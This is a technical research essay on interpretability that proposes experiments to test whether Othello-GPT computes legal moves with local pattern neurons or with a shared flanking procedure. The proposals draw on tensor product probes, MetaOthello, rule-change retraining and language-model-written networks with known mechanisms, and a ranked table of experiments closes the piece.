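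The main difficulty is choosing where to separate the board computation from the legal-move computation. The model starts computing legal moves before it has finished computing the board, so the residual stream after layer 4 already contains partial information about which moves are legal. If the written rules only supplement the remaining layers, that information could account for some of the rules' apparent success. The rules should therefore produce the final logits from the decoded board alone. Even then, a good fit would show that the rules describe the model's behavior, but not that the model's parts are organized in the same way as the rules.

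### Looking for parts that serve many squares

The constrained probe of Lee and colleagues, called a tensor product probe, offers a way to look for shared parts directly. A linear map turns the model's activation into a matrix T, which the probe combines with its vectors r_s for square s and f_c for contents c:

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ T f_c

The probe reaches 99% accuracy with only 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each of the contents. Ordinary compression of the linear probes to the same size reaches 85%, so the shared square and contents vectors capture something more specific than redundancy in the linear probes.

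The square vectors also reflect the shape of the board. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors to a given square were its true neighbours on the board. The numbers of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% for a probe trained on artificial activations, which used a random vector for each combination of square and contents. The probe and the statistics of Othello boards therefore explain some of the geometry, but not all of it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model uses this structure, and they leave its relation to the model's mechanisms to future work.

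A natural extension would look for the intermediate step of a general procedure, which is whether a YOURS disc is flanked in a given direction. The researcher would replace f_c with a vector g_d for each of the eight directions and train the probe to predict whether the disc on s is flanked in direction d. In 336 combinations of square and direction, the square has a neighbor on both sides along that direction. The probe would train on three quarters of these combinations and be tested on the rest. It should work on the held-out combinations if the model represents flanking in a shared format, and do much worse if the information exists only in separate pattern neurons.

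A linear probe can decode whether a disc is flanked even if the model uses only a list of local rules, so the test needs lines where none of those rules apply. A pattern neuron for C0 should fire only when C0 is EMPTY, but in the general procedure D1 can count as flanked even when C0 is occupied. If the probe correctly decodes whether D1 is flanked in such positions, that would be evidence of an intermediate step that doesn't depend on one particular move.

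A probe that receives only the contents of the board should serve as a baseline, because flanking is correlated with those contents. The test should also exclude lines through the latest move, because the model has to work out which discs that move flipped. If a signal remains, the last step is to edit it. Marking D1 as flanked, without changing the board, should make an empty C0 legal, and the same edit should work for other squares and directions. A negative result would be weak evidence against a shared procedure, since such a procedure could store its intermediate results in a form that this probe can't read.

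### Changing the rules

Retraining a model on games where the rule is changed at some squares can show how far it shares components across squares. If one component handles a direction for many squares, the retraining should also change predictions at squares where the rule stayed the same. If the model uses separate local rules, its predictions should change only where the new games require it.

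MetaOthello, by Chawla and colleagues, studies networks that learn two complete sets of rules. One variant keeps the standard rule for legal moves but flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked run. In another, a player can place a disc next to any of their own discs, and flanked discs disappear from the board. Every network scored above 0.98 on each of its games, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction.

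The network trained on both standard Othello and the two-disc variant used almost the same directions for the two games' boards. By the last layer, the remaining differences closely followed how often each square differs between the two games (R² = 0.95). The MLP in layer 3 produced most of the signal that identifies the game, and one attention head in layer 4 passed it on.

Chawla and colleagues tested this circuit on openings that are legal in both games. They measured how much of the probability on moves allowed by only one game went to standard Othello's moves. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it in the other lowered it to 0.01. A small circuit can therefore influence which game the network follows. But the two games have the same rule for legal moves, so the moves they allow differ only because different discs have flipped.

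The variant with disappearing discs does change the rule for legal moves. Very few of its training games stay legal in standard Othello for long. Chawla and colleagues estimate that about 19,500 of its 20 million games still fit standard Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. When a move list was legal in both games, the network mostly treated it as standard Othello. After layer 4, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%. Adding a vector for the variant after layer 1 or 2 strongly shifted the predictions towards the variant's legal moves.

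So a single vector can push the network from one rule for legal moves to another, at least on average across squares. The network could have a general procedure for each game, but a shared switch between two lists of local rules would have the same effect. The networks also learned both games in full from the start, so these results don't show whether changing a rule at some squares would change it at the others. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so we don't know how much the circuits vary between training runs.

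To test whether a rule change learned at some squares spreads to others, a researcher could continue training Othello-GPT on games in which flanking a single disc on the diagonal down and to the right no longer makes a move legal. The other rules, including how discs flip, would stay the same. The researcher would divide the squares at random into two halves and show the new rule for only one of them. The model would not be trained on its predictions at positions where the new rule would affect the other half, and the games would continue from those positions with moves that are legal under both the old and new rules. The training data would then fit a change at half the squares and a change at every square equally well.

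If the model has a shared procedure for that diagonal, moves should become less likely at the trained and untrained squares at about the same time. If it has local rules, only the trained squares should change. Further training can also damage a model in general, so the experiment needs to check that moves at the untrained squares that are legal along other lines keep their probability. The main confound is that a model with a shared procedure could learn exceptions for the trained squares without changing the procedure. Measuring both groups every few hundred training steps would help, because a brief change at the untrained squares would be evidence of shared parts even if the model later learned exceptions.

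### Building networks with a known answer

All of these tests have confounds, and nobody knows the correct answer for Othello-GPT, so the last proposal is to try the methods on networks built with a known mechanism. If a test gives the same result for a network built from local rules and one built with a shared procedure, it can't be used to distinguish them in Othello-GPT either.

Building such networks by hand used to be laborious, although Tracr, a compiler from 2023, can translate programs in a special language into transformer weights. The work became much easier on November 2, 2026, when Rikiya Takehi of MIT and collaborators showed in a blog post, covered by the Hindustan Times, that the language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks directly.

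Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the work with a network that plays the video game Breakout. In three runs, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original post. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original network were nonzero. Two language models independently translated that network back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Goworek and colleagues suggest using written networks as test cases for interpretability methods, but add that their relevance to ordinary trained networks has yet to be established.

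In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write and revise transformer weights for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, without any training. All 26 runs ended with 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. To check whether the networks were understandable, they gave a fresh Claude session a description of at most 200 words, from which it rebuilt each network, again with 100% accuracy.

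Their networks include mechanisms of both kinds. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by applying the same block of three neurons 1,000 times. Another classifies sentences as positive or negative with a separate neuron for each of 1,515 word patterns. The same method could therefore produce a matched pair of Othello networks, one with each kind of mechanism.

Both Othello networks would receive a board in the format of Othello-GPT's residual stream and return the legal moves. The local one would have 960 neurons, one per pattern. The other would have 336 units per layer, each recording whether the disc on one square is flanked in one direction. It would extend runs of flanked discs by one disc per layer, for up to six layers. Its units would be used for several moves. For example, E2 being flanked towards F3 makes D1 legal when D1 is EMPTY, and helps to make C0 legal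 when D1 is YOURS. Analysts would then apply the pattern search, the mediated share and the flanking probe without knowing which network was which.

A third network could use the same weights at every square of the board. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used a design that applies one small set of weights to every location, 128 times per step. Language models wrote the weights to play 20 unpublished games, and the best model's weights solved 56% of the test episodes. The four strongest models solved 97 to 100% when they could write ordinary Python programs instead.

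Lehmann's results also show that written networks don't look like trained ones, which is the main problem with using them. When the language models could design their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them programs in network form. In the fixed design, random noise as small as the first step of further training removed most of the written networks' success. Othello-GPT has dense weights, redundancy and self-repair, so a method that works on a written network may fail on it.

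A researcher could make the test networks more realistic by randomly rotating their internal directions, adding backup neurons, and training an ordinary network to reproduce both the intermediate values and the outputs of a written one. Training might introduce other ways of computing the answer, so the researcher would have to check that disabling the intended mechanism still has the intended effect.

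### Which experiments to do first

The ranking below puts the most decisive experiment first. Both columns are estimates.

| Proposed experiment | How decisive | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a pattern out of training | High if the model still finds the move, moderate if it doesn't | High: several full training runs |
| Change a rule at half the squares | High if the change spreads, moderate if it doesn't | Medium: new games and further training |
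| Hold pattern neurons still | Moderate, because the neurons may only pass on a result | Low: existing model |
| Look for shared flanking signals | Moderate if edits to the signal work, low if the probe finds nothing | Medium: new probes and edits |
| Sort edits by rarity and length | Moderate if there are irregular gaps, low if there are none | Low: existing model |
| Replace layers with written rules | Low to moderate, because it mainly describes behaviour | Medium: fitting and comparing rules |
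| Build networks with a known answer | None alone, but it shows which other results to trust | Low to medium |

Even the experiments that need the most computation are feasible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each move, so one pass through 20 million games needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would probably take a modern data-centre GPU less than an hour. Chawla and colleagues made 250 passes, which would take days, but they report that training converges well before that. The total computation depends mostly on the number of models, since the left-out pattern needs a matched control and several training runs of each.

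The written networks are a sensible place to start because they take little effort to build and could show that the mediated share or the flanking probe can't separate the two mechanisms even under ideal conditions. Sorting the edits could come next, to show which patterns the model handles well and which it handles poorly. The best pattern to leave out of training is one the standard model handles well, because a failure in the new model would then be much easier to attribute to the missing games.
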